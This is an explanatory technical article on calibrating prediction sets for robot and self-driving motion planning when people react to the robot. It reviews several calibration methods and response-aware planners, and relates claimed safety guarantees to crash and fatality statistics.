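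### The circle between plan and calibration

Suppose engineers record pedestrians near a slow, cautious car, and 95% of them stay within 1 m of their forecast positions. Using this 1 m radius, the planner lets the car drive faster and pass closer. Some pedestrians respond by hesitating or stepping back, so the radius needed for 95% coverage rises to 1.5 m, and the 1 m radius used to make the plan is now too small.

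If the engineers recalibrate the radius to 1.5 m, the car keeps further away, the pedestrians no longer step back, and the errors fall again. The next recalibration gives 1 m, which brings back the faster plan. The radius can alternate between the two values indefinitely, and coverage fails every second time.

The larger radius is safe in this example because the plan it produces needs a radius of only 1 m. In general, a radius is valid if it is at least as large as the errors under its plan. Engineers can measure those errors only by carrying out the plan or simulating people's reactions to it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

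Researchers have proposed several fixes that keep the prediction set but calibrate it differently. All of them also require the planner to find a feasible plan.

| Repair | What it promises | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal prediction | The share of misses approaches α in the long run | Many observations while the robot operates |
| Interaction-aware conformal prediction | Coverage for the current plan, once plan and radius stop changing | An accurate simulator of people's reactions |
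| Robust calibration | Coverage of 1 − α for any shift up to a stated size | A correct limit on the shift |
| Bounded policy updates | Coverage for each new plan before the robot uses it | A correct limit on how strongly people react |

### Enlarging the set after a miss

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, calibrate while the robot is moving. They replace the fixed failure rate α with a working rate $\alpha_t$ and update it after each observation:

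$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the person was outside the prediction set and 0 otherwise, and γ is a learning rate. The rank rule then uses the robot's recent forecast errors to turn the new working rate into a radius. With α and γ both at 0.05, one miss lowers the working rate from 5% to 0.25%, which enlarges the set. Each success raises the rate by 0.25 percentage points, so it takes 19 successes to undo one miss.

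The guarantee follows from adding up these updates, so it does not require exchangeability. Over $T$ steps, the working rate changes by γ(α$T$ − number of misses). If it falls to zero or below, the set includes everything physically possible, and the next observation cannot be a miss. The working rate therefore never falls below −γ, and

$$\frac{\text{number of misses}}{T}\ \le\ \alpha+\frac{\alpha_0+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

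In the example, if the working rate starts at 0.05, the last term is $2/T$, so the share of misses is at most 15% after 20 steps and 7% after 100.

Coverage at any particular moment can differ greatly from this average. Suppose a robot makes 100 forecasts of a pedestrian. In 95 of them, the pedestrian is walking steadily some distance away, and the forecasts are right. In the other five, the robot comes close, the pedestrian stops abruptly, and every forecast misses. The share of misses is exactly 5%, but coverage is zero when the robot is close to the pedestrian, which is when it matters most. The set also grows only after the first miss, when the person may already be too close. Longer forecasts take longer to correct, because the robot must wait two seconds to find out whether a two-second forecast was right.

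Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to avoid a flying frisbee, with 1,000 throws at each of two failure rates. The drone avoided the frisbee in at least 99% of the runs where the planner found feasible plans. But the planner found them in only 81% to 84% of runs, compared with about 97% for a planner that assumed bell-shaped forecast errors. Dixit and colleagues attribute the lower rate to sudden jumps in the size of the set when the learning rate is too high. The test does not address the circular problem, because a frisbee does not react to a drone.

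The circles in such a method can waste space if forecasts tend to be wrong in one direction, as they may be in a stream of people walking the same way. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, use ellipses instead. Their robot estimates the shape of each ellipse from past errors and adjusts its scale $q_t$ separately:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\gamma(e_t-\alpha).$$

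The program runs several learning rates in parallel and favours those that have recently worked best.

Li and colleagues trained the robot among 20 simulated people in a 12 m by 12 m space, then changed how the people moved. In one test, people crossed the robot's route at about 1.8 m/s, much faster than in training. The target was 90% coverage for each forecast. The table gives the results for forecasts a quarter of a second ahead.

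| Time since the start | Coverage with circles | Coverage with ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| 10 s | 52.3% | 74.0% |
| 20 s | 91.4% | 89.7% |

Even with ellipses, coverage fell sharply partway through the runs. It later recovered, but this may be partly because only the longer runs were still going, since the robot's average navigation time was about 17 seconds. Across the crossing and merging tests, the ellipses still had higher average coverage, and their average area was 60% smaller.

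The robot collided in 21.4% of the crossing runs with ellipses and 25.5% with circles. The rate with ellipses was 2.2% under the original conditions. Li and colleagues also cap the size of the sets, so even the long-run coverage guarantee no longer holds. When a crowd changes suddenly, a planner may need larger sets than the cap allows.

### Recalibrating for each new plan

A robot with a simulator can test people's reactions before it moves. The method in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* alternates between planning and calibration:

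1. Plan a path as if the forecasts were exact.
2. Simulate people reacting to that path several times, with different goals.
3. Compare their simulated movements with the forecasts and calibrate a radius for each future step.
4. Plan again with these radii, then return to step 2.

The loop ends when the plan and the radii stop changing, or after a maximum number of rounds. A penalty for departing from the previous plan discourages switching like that in the 1 m and 1.5 m example.

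The safety theorem applies only if the loop has converged, meaning that the latest plan produces the same human behaviour as the one before. It also gives a weak bound for groups, because it adds up the failure rates for every person and every step. The experiments used α = 0.05 and five future steps, so the bound on the failure probability is 25% for one person and 250% for ten, which guarantees nothing about the group. To guarantee 95% safety for all ten, α would have to be 0.001.

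In 100 simulated runs among ten people, the robot carried out five steps of each plan before planning again. The interaction-aware regions covered a person's path for all five steps in 93% of cases on average, compared with 85% for radii calibrated without a robot present. Both exceeded the 75% target, but the better coverage did not lead to more successful runs. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98% of runs with the interaction-aware regions and 99% with the radii calibrated without a robot. When it replanned after every step, the success rates were 97% and 100%, respectively.

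One round of recalibration worked about as well as ten. The paper attributes this to its use of ORCA, the pedestrian simulator from Lindemann and colleagues' experiments, for both calibration and testing. If real people react differently from the simulated pedestrians, more rounds will make the plan consistent with the simulator but may not make it safer.

### Allowing for a shift of limited size

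Robust calibration enlarges the set in advance to allow for differences between the calibration data and the new situation. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine this with artificial data. They train a diffusion model to generate forecast errors for different conditions, such as traffic densities. The robot then observes the current conditions, generates matching errors and calibrates on them.

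The generated errors will not match the real ones exactly, so the method adds a margin to the radius. Suppose each generated error can be paired with a real one so that no pair differs by more than 0.3 m. If 95% of the generated errors are below 1.2 m, at least 95% of the real ones are below 1.5 m, so a margin of 0.3 m restores the coverage.

The guarantee depends on that limit, which Rahaman and colleagues estimate from recordings made under the new conditions or the most similar conditions for which they have recordings. If the estimate is too low, the coverage can fall below its target.

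The method was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other road users, under ten sets of conditions, five of which had been used to train the diffusion model. Calibrating once under the original conditions led to frequent safety violations when the robot followed a single plan from the start. Using generated data without the extra margin also led to violations. With the margin, the regions met the 90% coverage target in all ten sets of conditions, and the robot was almost always safe. Replanning prevented many collisions even when coverage failed.

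Computing time may be an obstacle. Rahaman and colleagues report that planning took less than half a second per step with 500 to 1,000 generated samples, but each simulation step lasted only an eighth of a second.

The researchers created the changes in these tests by setting the other road users' speeds and goals. Rahaman and colleagues leave changes caused by the robot's own behaviour to future work. Their margin could cover those changes too, if engineers knew how large they could be.

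### Bounding how far a new plan can move people

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate such a limit from how much the plan changes. In each episode, their robot carries out the same plan many times while engineers record the forecast errors. The engineers then choose a radius for the next plan. The first radius must already be safe, so they start with a very large one.

Write $r_j$ for the radius used to plan episode $j$, and $q_j$ for the radius calibrated on the errors from that episode. The method assumes two limits:

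- If the robot's commands change by one unit, a person's position at any step changes by at most β metres.
- If the radius changes by one metre, the robot's commands change by at most $L$ units.

Their product is the gain, $\kappa=\beta L$. If the radius changes from $r_j$ to $r_{j+1}$, people's paths can move by at most κ times that change. The new radius must cover the measured errors plus this possible movement:

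$$r_{j+1}\ \ge\ q_j+\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j| .$$

When the measured radius is smaller than the old one, the planning radius can shrink, so $|r_{j+1}-r_j|=r_j-r_{j+1}$. Moving the terms with $r_{j+1}$ to the left gives $(1+\kappa)r_{j+1}\ge q_j+\kappa r_j$, and the smallest safe choice is

$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

Suppose the old radius is 2 m, the newly measured one is 1 m and κ is 0.5. The next radius is (1 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5, or 1.33 m. This 0.67 m reduction could move people by up to 0.33 m, and adding that to the measured 1 m gives the new radius. If the measured radius stays at 1 m, the next two radii are 1.11 m and 1.04 m.

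When the measured radius is larger than the old one, the same reasoning gives $r_{j+1}=(q_j-\kappa r_j)/(1-\kappa)$ if κ is below 1. With an old radius of 1 m, a measured radius of 1.2 m and the same gain, the next radius is 1.4 m. It must exceed the measured value because the more cautious plan may change how people move.

If the assumed limits are right and a feasible plan exists, each new plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α from its first use, whereas the interaction-aware method guarantees safety only after convergence. The 1 − α guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, but this applies to each episode separately. With δ = 0.05, the allowed failure probabilities for 20 episodes add up to 100%, so the theorem does not guarantee that all 20 calibration samples are good enough.

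### A pedestrian and five quadcopters

In the first test, a simulated car passed a pedestrian who moved away as it approached. By design, the predictor did not model this reaction. Each episode had 1,000 five-second runs, and the target was 90% coverage. With the bounded updates, the radius shrank from its large starting value and settled near 0.78 m, while coverage stayed at or above the target.

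Naive recalibration, which used each measured radius directly for the next plan, lost nearly all coverage in the early episodes. Coverage recovered once the radius stabilised. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 m, and coverage also fell to nearly zero.

Coverage fell so far because the pedestrian's random movement was small. Without the reaction to the car, the pedestrian's position after five seconds would have had a standard deviation of only about 11 cm in each direction. A reaction that shifted the pedestrian by several tens of centimetres could therefore move almost every path out of the tube. Since the pedestrian moved away from the car, leaving the tube did not necessarily mean a collision, but the safety proof no longer applied.

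The second test used a simulated quadcopter flying among five others. The radius started at 8 m, fell to 3.82 m after one update and settled at about 1 m. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goal than it did with the other calibration methods.

This test is less informative about the repair, because every calibration method kept the quadcopter safe in all runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in a group with the same aim, so a change in one quadcopter's plan affected them little. The guarantee for the group is also weaker than the 90% target. The researchers calibrated a radius for each neighbour at 90% coverage and used the largest. This guarantees 90% coverage for each neighbour separately, but by Boole's inequality only 50% for all five together.

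The quadcopter test used κ = 0.6, which meets the safety guarantee's requirement of κ below 1 but not the convergence theorem's requirement of κ below 1/3. Ignoring sampling error, the theorem shows that each update multiplies the radius's distance from its final value by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). At κ = 0.6 this factor is 3, so the distance could triple, and the theorem does not guarantee the convergence observed in the test. The factor of 3 comes from updates that enlarge the radius. For updates that shrink it, the proof gives 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75, which may explain why a radius that started far too large still settled.

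### Can the limit be known for real people?

The formula for β adds up the largest possible effect of each change over the whole run, and this sum can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the pedestrian simulation, if the car never comes closer than 0.8 m, the formula implies that a 1 m/s change in the car's velocity could move the pedestrian by about 190 m within five seconds, although the pedestrian's speed is at most about 1.5 m/s, apart from small random movements. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be far too cautious and suggest estimating β and $L$ by trying a range of radii and taking the steepest change observed.

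β is easier to measure in a simulation than on a street. It is defined by comparing the same person, with the same intentions, under two different robot plans. A simulator can repeat a run with the same random numbers, but engineers cannot repeat a real encounter. They could compare large groups of people instead, because the guarantee only requires a limit on how much the calibrated radius changes. But to measure that change, they would have to try the plans on real people, including plans they do not yet know to be safe.

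Abrupt decisions are harder to handle. In the running example, the oncoming driver might wait if the automated car approaches at 10 m/s but turn if it approaches at 9.9 m/s. After two seconds, this 0.1 m/s change in the plan could make a 10 m difference to the driver's position, so β would have to be at least 100 m per m/s. κ would then be below 1 only if the planner hardly changed its commands when the radius changed.

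The plan can also change abruptly. A slightly larger radius may close the gap on a pedestrian's left, so the robot passes on the right instead. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show that $L$ exists for convex planning problems with a single best solution, but keeping a minimum distance from a person is not a convex constraint. They also offer a version that finds a suitable radius by running the planner repeatedly, which doesn't require $L$ but still requires β.

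A limit on people's reactions is most plausible when the robot makes small changes and people adjust gradually, as when a delivery robot passes pedestrians on a wide pavement. It is much less plausible at a junction, where a small change can decide who goes first.

### Planners that predict people's responses

A planner can also use people's reactions. In the running example, the automated car could edge into the junction to find out whether the oncoming driver will let it turn first. A planner that predicts the same driver behaviour whether or not the car edges forward will assign no benefit to doing so.

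In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) train a neural network on the joint movements of a robot car and the cars around it. The planner uses this network to find a rule that chooses the robot's next position from what all the cars have done so far. Since the rule can respond at every step, it needs no branching time. The researchers call this active contingency planning, as opposed to passive contingency planning, which prepares for different behaviours but ignores the robot's influence on them.

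The planner was tested in the CARLA driving simulator on a left turn, an overtaking manoeuvre and a right turn. In each, the other driver might or might not make room. The table gives the number of runs in which the robot was as quick as an expert and had no near-collision.

| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active contingency plan | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
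| One fixed path | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Assumes that others will follow its plan for them | 9 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The planner with a fixed path reached its goal in all 90 runs, but it was always slower than the expert. In the left turn, it waited for the oncoming car to pass even when that driver would have yielded. The planner in the last row chose the most convenient joint movement for all the cars, as if it controlled them, and had a near-collision whenever the other driver did not yield.

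These results show how much a planner can gain from a good model of people's responses. The other drivers followed hand-written rules, however, so the results don't establish that such a model is available for real traffic. The network learned from runs with the same kinds of scripted behaviour, though at different locations from the test. Rhinehart and colleagues also provide no coverage guarantee, so if real drivers yield less often than the network predicts, the method doesn't limit the resulting failure rate.

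Game theory offers another way to predict responses. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) gives the person a cost function for each possible intent. For each intent, the planner computes a branch for the robot and a path for the person. The robot's branches share a first segment, as in an ordinary contingency plan. The planner looks for an equilibrium, in which neither side can reduce its cost by changing only its own movements. The person's path in each branch therefore adapts to the robot's path.

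In the main example from Peters and colleagues, a car approaches a jaywalking pedestrian who may continue to the right or turn back to the left. A planner that commits to the more likely intent may end up on a collision course. If the planner instead assumes that the uncertainty will last for the whole planning horizon, both sides of the road seem blocked and the car brakes hard. The contingency game slows the car at first, then steers it past the pedestrian on the free side. Peters and colleagues report that in simulated driving, the game closed the gap between committing to one intent and assuming that the uncertainty will last.

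The method assumes that the person acts rationally under one of the listed intents and that the robot can estimate when the intent will become clear. The planner assumes that all uncertainty about the intent disappears at that moment. If a pedestrian is looking at a phone and has not noticed the car, the model may still predict that they will slow down for it, and the planner then leaves too little room.

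Even two rational drivers can misunderstand each other. At the junction in the running example, the oncoming driver's best response is to wait if the automated car drives on, and the automated car's best response is to stop if the oncoming driver turns. Both outcomes are equilibria. If the automated car plans for the first and the oncoming driver expects the second, the car drives on while the driver turns, and they may collide.

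Calibration could be combined with a response model. A predictor that anticipates most of a person's reaction leaves smaller errors, which should change less when the robot's plan changes. In the car–pedestrian test, a predictor that included the pedestrian's reaction would have removed most of the shift that made naive recalibration fail. The response model would then let the robot use more of the available space, and the guarantee would depend only on a limit for the reactions the model still gets wrong.

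## Judging a claimed guarantee

A proof that a planner is safe with 95% probability can be correct without establishing how often a car using that planner will hit someone. What the 95% implies about collisions depends on the conditions attached to it, and six questions are enough to identify most of them.

1. Which cases does the probability average over? A set with 95% average coverage can fail in most encounters of one dangerous kind, and a limit on the long-run share of misses gives no probability for the next encounter.
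2. Does the limit apply to each step or to the whole run? A 5% limit per step can allow far more than 5% of runs to fail.
3. How long is a run? A 5% chance of failure in a year and a 5% chance in two and a half seconds both count as "95% safe".
4. Whose behaviour does the guarantee assume? Errors measured on simulated pedestrians, or on people with no robot nearby, may be too small for people who react to the robot.
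5. Do runs without a feasible plan count as failures? The drone of Dixit and colleagues avoided the frisbee in at least 99% of the runs with feasible plans, but if all the other runs count as failures, its success rate falls to between 80% and 84%.
6. Did the researchers test the software that the theorem describes? In their CARLA experiment, Lindemann and colleagues tested a more permissive controller.

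### Failure rates per hour and per mile

A planner that fails with probability α in every window of $W$ seconds fails on average once every $W/\alpha$ seconds of driving.

| Allowed failure rate | Window | Average driving time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 s | 50 seconds |
| 0.001 | 10 s | 2.8 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 s | 3.2 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10 s | 32 years |

The first row has the values from Lindemann and colleagues' first experiment. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, use the values in the second row to argue that published guarantees are far too weak for traffic. The lowest failure rate they found in the planning literature was 0.001 per planning horizon, and several kinds of model had been used only at rates of 0.01 or 0.05. They estimate that human drivers' failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per ten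 seconds and conclude that an automated car needs a rate of 10⁻⁸ or less.

Crash statistics offer a check on that target. At 30 mph, a car covers a twelfth of a mile in ten seconds, so dividing a rate per mile by 12 gives a rate per ten seconds. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares driverless taxis run by the US company Waymo with human drivers in the same cities between 2021 and 2024, excluding motorways. It counts crashes serious enough for a police report. Waymo's own published comparison gives a separate figure for serious injuries. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, gives a national rate for deaths in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

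| Event | Per million miles | Per ten seconds at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash, human drivers | 4.06 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Police-reportable crash, driverless Waymo cars | 1.28 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Crash with a serious injury or death, human drivers where Waymo operates | 0.21 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Traffic deaths, whole US, 2025 | 0.011 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A rate of 10⁻⁸ is therefore a sensible target if "failure" means a crash that seriously injures someone. It is too lenient for deaths and stricter than necessary if a failure only means passing someone at 1.9 m instead of 2 m. A planner with a failure rate of 0.001 per ten seconds would have 12,000 failures per million miles. Even if only one in a thousand of those failures were a crash, the crash rate would be three times the human rate of police-reported crashes.

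### Forecasting very rare behaviour

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether prediction models could support such a low rate. They cut highD, a collection of drone recordings of cars on German motorways, into ten-second pieces. They gave the models the first two seconds and the surrounding traffic, and used them to predict a region for the car's path over the remaining eight.

The researchers made the task unrealistically easy. Every test case had close matches in the training data, with similar surrounding traffic and positions within two feet over the first two seconds. The researchers also gave the models the car's target lane. Since a real planner would soon replan, they counted a car as leaving the region only if it left within a two-second replanning horizon.

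Even so, models that assume bell-shaped errors gave usable probabilities only down to a failure rate of about 0.01. Combining up to four bell curves did not help at lower rates. The noisy-rational model has the same weakness here, because its formula reduces to a bell curve when the person's goal is to follow one best path. Cheng and colleagues also drew the tube five standard deviations wide, a width at which the model predicts that a car will leave the tube about once in ten million cases. The tube spilled into the neighbouring lanes, so a planner that avoided all of it could hardly drive alongside another car. It is this wide because drivers who normally keep their lane occasionally swerve.

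An experiment with artificial data shows that the assumed shape was a cause of such errors. When the data followed a bell curve, the fitted model was accurate. When the researchers added uneven noise, points fell outside the predicted region about ten times as often as the model implied, and more training data made no difference.

Quantile regression does not assume a shape for the distribution. In this test it fitted the smallest convex tube that held the required share of recorded paths. It did much better than the bell curve at failure rates above 0.1 but deteriorated quickly at lower rates, because hardly any recorded paths lie outside a tube meant for rare failures. With a million artificial examples, it was accurate down to a failure rate of about 0.001.

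Scenario optimisation draws a region around the recorded paths and uses the number of paths to calculate a limit on the failure rate. The method was conservative in testing, where about 5% of paths left the regions, compared with an expected 14%. But even with 40,000 recordings of equivalent situations, the limit was still about 10⁻⁴.

A network that generates random futures at 0.05 seconds per sample would take 58 days to draw 10⁸ samples. Hardware can shorten this; the program of Lu, Bui and colleagues could draw that many samples from its simpler model in under two minutes. The samples would still have to include rare behaviour at the right frequency, and a generative network can fail to learn the true distribution even when its training appears to have succeeded.

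Recognising a driver's intent with this much certainty is also slow. Suppose each observed movement of the oncoming car in the running example is five times as likely if the driver is going straight as if the driver is about to turn. Starting from a 10% chance of a turn, the automated car needs 11 independent observations to bring that chance below 10⁻⁸. At two observations a second, this takes 5.5 seconds, but the car has only 1.75 seconds before it must brake.

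### Would more data help?

In the motorway tests, quantile regression needed ten times as many recordings to be accurate at a failure rate ten times lower. Cheng and colleagues extrapolate that a rate of 10⁻⁸ would require recordings of trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and lorries in the US drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. They add a lower bound from learning theory on the data needed for a failure rate α, which also grows at least in proportion to 1/α, and conclude that other methods could not scale better.

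The projection goes far beyond the measured range, so "trillions" is a rough figure. It also concerns fitting the shape of a tube, whereas conformal calibration adjusts a single number and needs far fewer examples. For α = 10⁻⁸, the rank rule requires about 100 million independent examples. To be 95% sure that the calibration sample was not lucky, engineers would need about 300 million.

A hundred million ten-second windows at 30 mph add up to 8.3 million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, enough for more than three billion such windows. The number of recordings is therefore no longer the obstacle it was in 2021, at least for the largest fleet, but three other obstacles remain.

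Windows from the same drive are not independent, and people in them were reacting to the planner the car was using at the time. The radius would also be the largest of 100 million errors, so one wild swerve or tracking mistake could make the set too big to plan around. And the guarantee would average over mostly uneventful driving. If one window in 1,000 contains an oncoming car that might turn, the set could fail in one such encounter in 100,000 and still meet the overall limit of 10⁻⁸, provided it never failed elsewhere. Calibrating those encounters separately at 10⁻⁸ would take 8.3 billion miles of driving.

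Most people who leave the prediction set do so harmlessly, but relying on this to relax the coverage saves no data unless a trustworthy simulator can supply the departures. If only one departure in 1,000 led to a collision, a coverage failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would be enough. But engineers would have to demonstrate that one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 departures without a collision. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, they would need about 300 million windows to observe that many departures.

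### How much a test can show

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p\approx 3/n$, so after 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The CARLA result, one failure in 100 runs, is compatible at 95% confidence with any true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, which includes rates above the 5% target.

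For deaths, the same rule gives 275 million miles, which is three divided by the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock did their calculation. Ten or even 100 flawless rides therefore prove very little. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the 275 million figure from their study, *Driving to Safety*, which concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before cars go on sale. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* (2026) points out that regulators would like proof of safety before a large deployment, but only a large deployment produces the data.

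Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough for some firm comparisons with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). They found no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence because, at the human rate in their data, the expected number over that distance is only 1.1, and the chance of seeing none is about a third. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved Waymo cars, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault.

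Waymo's own later figures imply about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large, but the comparison depends on how well the human benchmark matches Waymo's routes.

These numbers need careful reading because Teoh and colleagues had to judge from written descriptions whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates the effect of the empty cars. In the crashes compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cases and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap. Jang also finds that a common way of selecting driverless crashes from the federal files picks out almost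 only Waymo's, because Cruise recorded its crashes under a different label.

One of Jang's findings bears directly on the running example. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. However, a language model classified the crashes, and a cruder check without the model did not confirm the difference in every comparison.

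A crash rate does not test a coverage theorem, because it measures the whole system, including the other drivers who brake in time. It also applies only to one company's software on the roads where that software has driven, so a different planner would need its own driving record.

Simulation can at least expose a bad planner quickly. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a test of the planning module from Autoware Universe, a driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver, even though the simulator gave it everyone's exact position. A much lower crash rate in simulation would be harder to interpret, because it would depend on whether the simulated drivers do the rare things that real drivers do.

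### Assumptions in place of data

Cheng and colleagues propose using knowledge of traffic rules. Engineers would write down a contract that they assume road users keep, such as never pretending to yield to a merging car and then speeding up to hit it. Within those limits, a learned model would predict what people usually do. This replaces the missing data with an assumption that people always keep the contract. If one driver in 10,000 breaks it, the proof does not cover one encounter in 10,000, and showing that breaches are rarer than 10⁻⁸ would again take 300 million encounters.

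Combining safety layers can reduce the testing needed to support a guarantee, but the usual calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If two layers each fail once in 10,000 cases, and do so independently, both fail together once in 100 million. Engineers can check each layer with about 30,000 tests without a failure. But if the second layer fails in even 1% of the cases that defeat the first, both fail together once in a million cases, which is 100 times as often. Cheng and colleagues accept that independence may be a reasonable assumption for sensors, but not for predictions of human behaviour. Two predictors trained on ordinary driving are likely to miss the same swerve.

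Evidence from the design can also reduce the road-test mileage needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) combines such evidence with road tests using a cautious form of Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends. In a simple calculation of this kind, engineers are 90% confident before any road test that their car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and they assume the worst about the remaining 10%. About 75 million miles without a death would then make them 95% confident that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate. They would need about 270 million miles without the prior evidence, and almost 300 million if their initial confidence were only 50%. The saving depends entirely on the initial 90%, so an auditor should check what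 evidence supports that figure.

A worst-case fallback, such as an emergency stop, needs no probability for what the other driver will do, but for many fallbacks the car must decide when to start. Zheng and colleagues point out that these methods assume the car has observed the hazard or reliably inferred it. In their example, the car treats another vehicle's lane change as settled once the estimated probability passes 0.95. Even if that estimate is well calibrated, a decision made right at the threshold is wrong one time in 20. They also find that formal guarantees are typical for physical hazards, while protection against unfamiliar situations still relies heavily on testing.

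Fail-safe trajectories, which always keep a verified stop ready, use limits on what other road users can legally and physically do, and on what the car can do, instead of data about behaviour. If the car in the running example waits the full 1.75 seconds and can then brake at only 3 m/s² because the road is wet, it stops about 4 metres past the crossing point. Engineers can at least measure this braking limit directly by repeating the stop on a wet test track.
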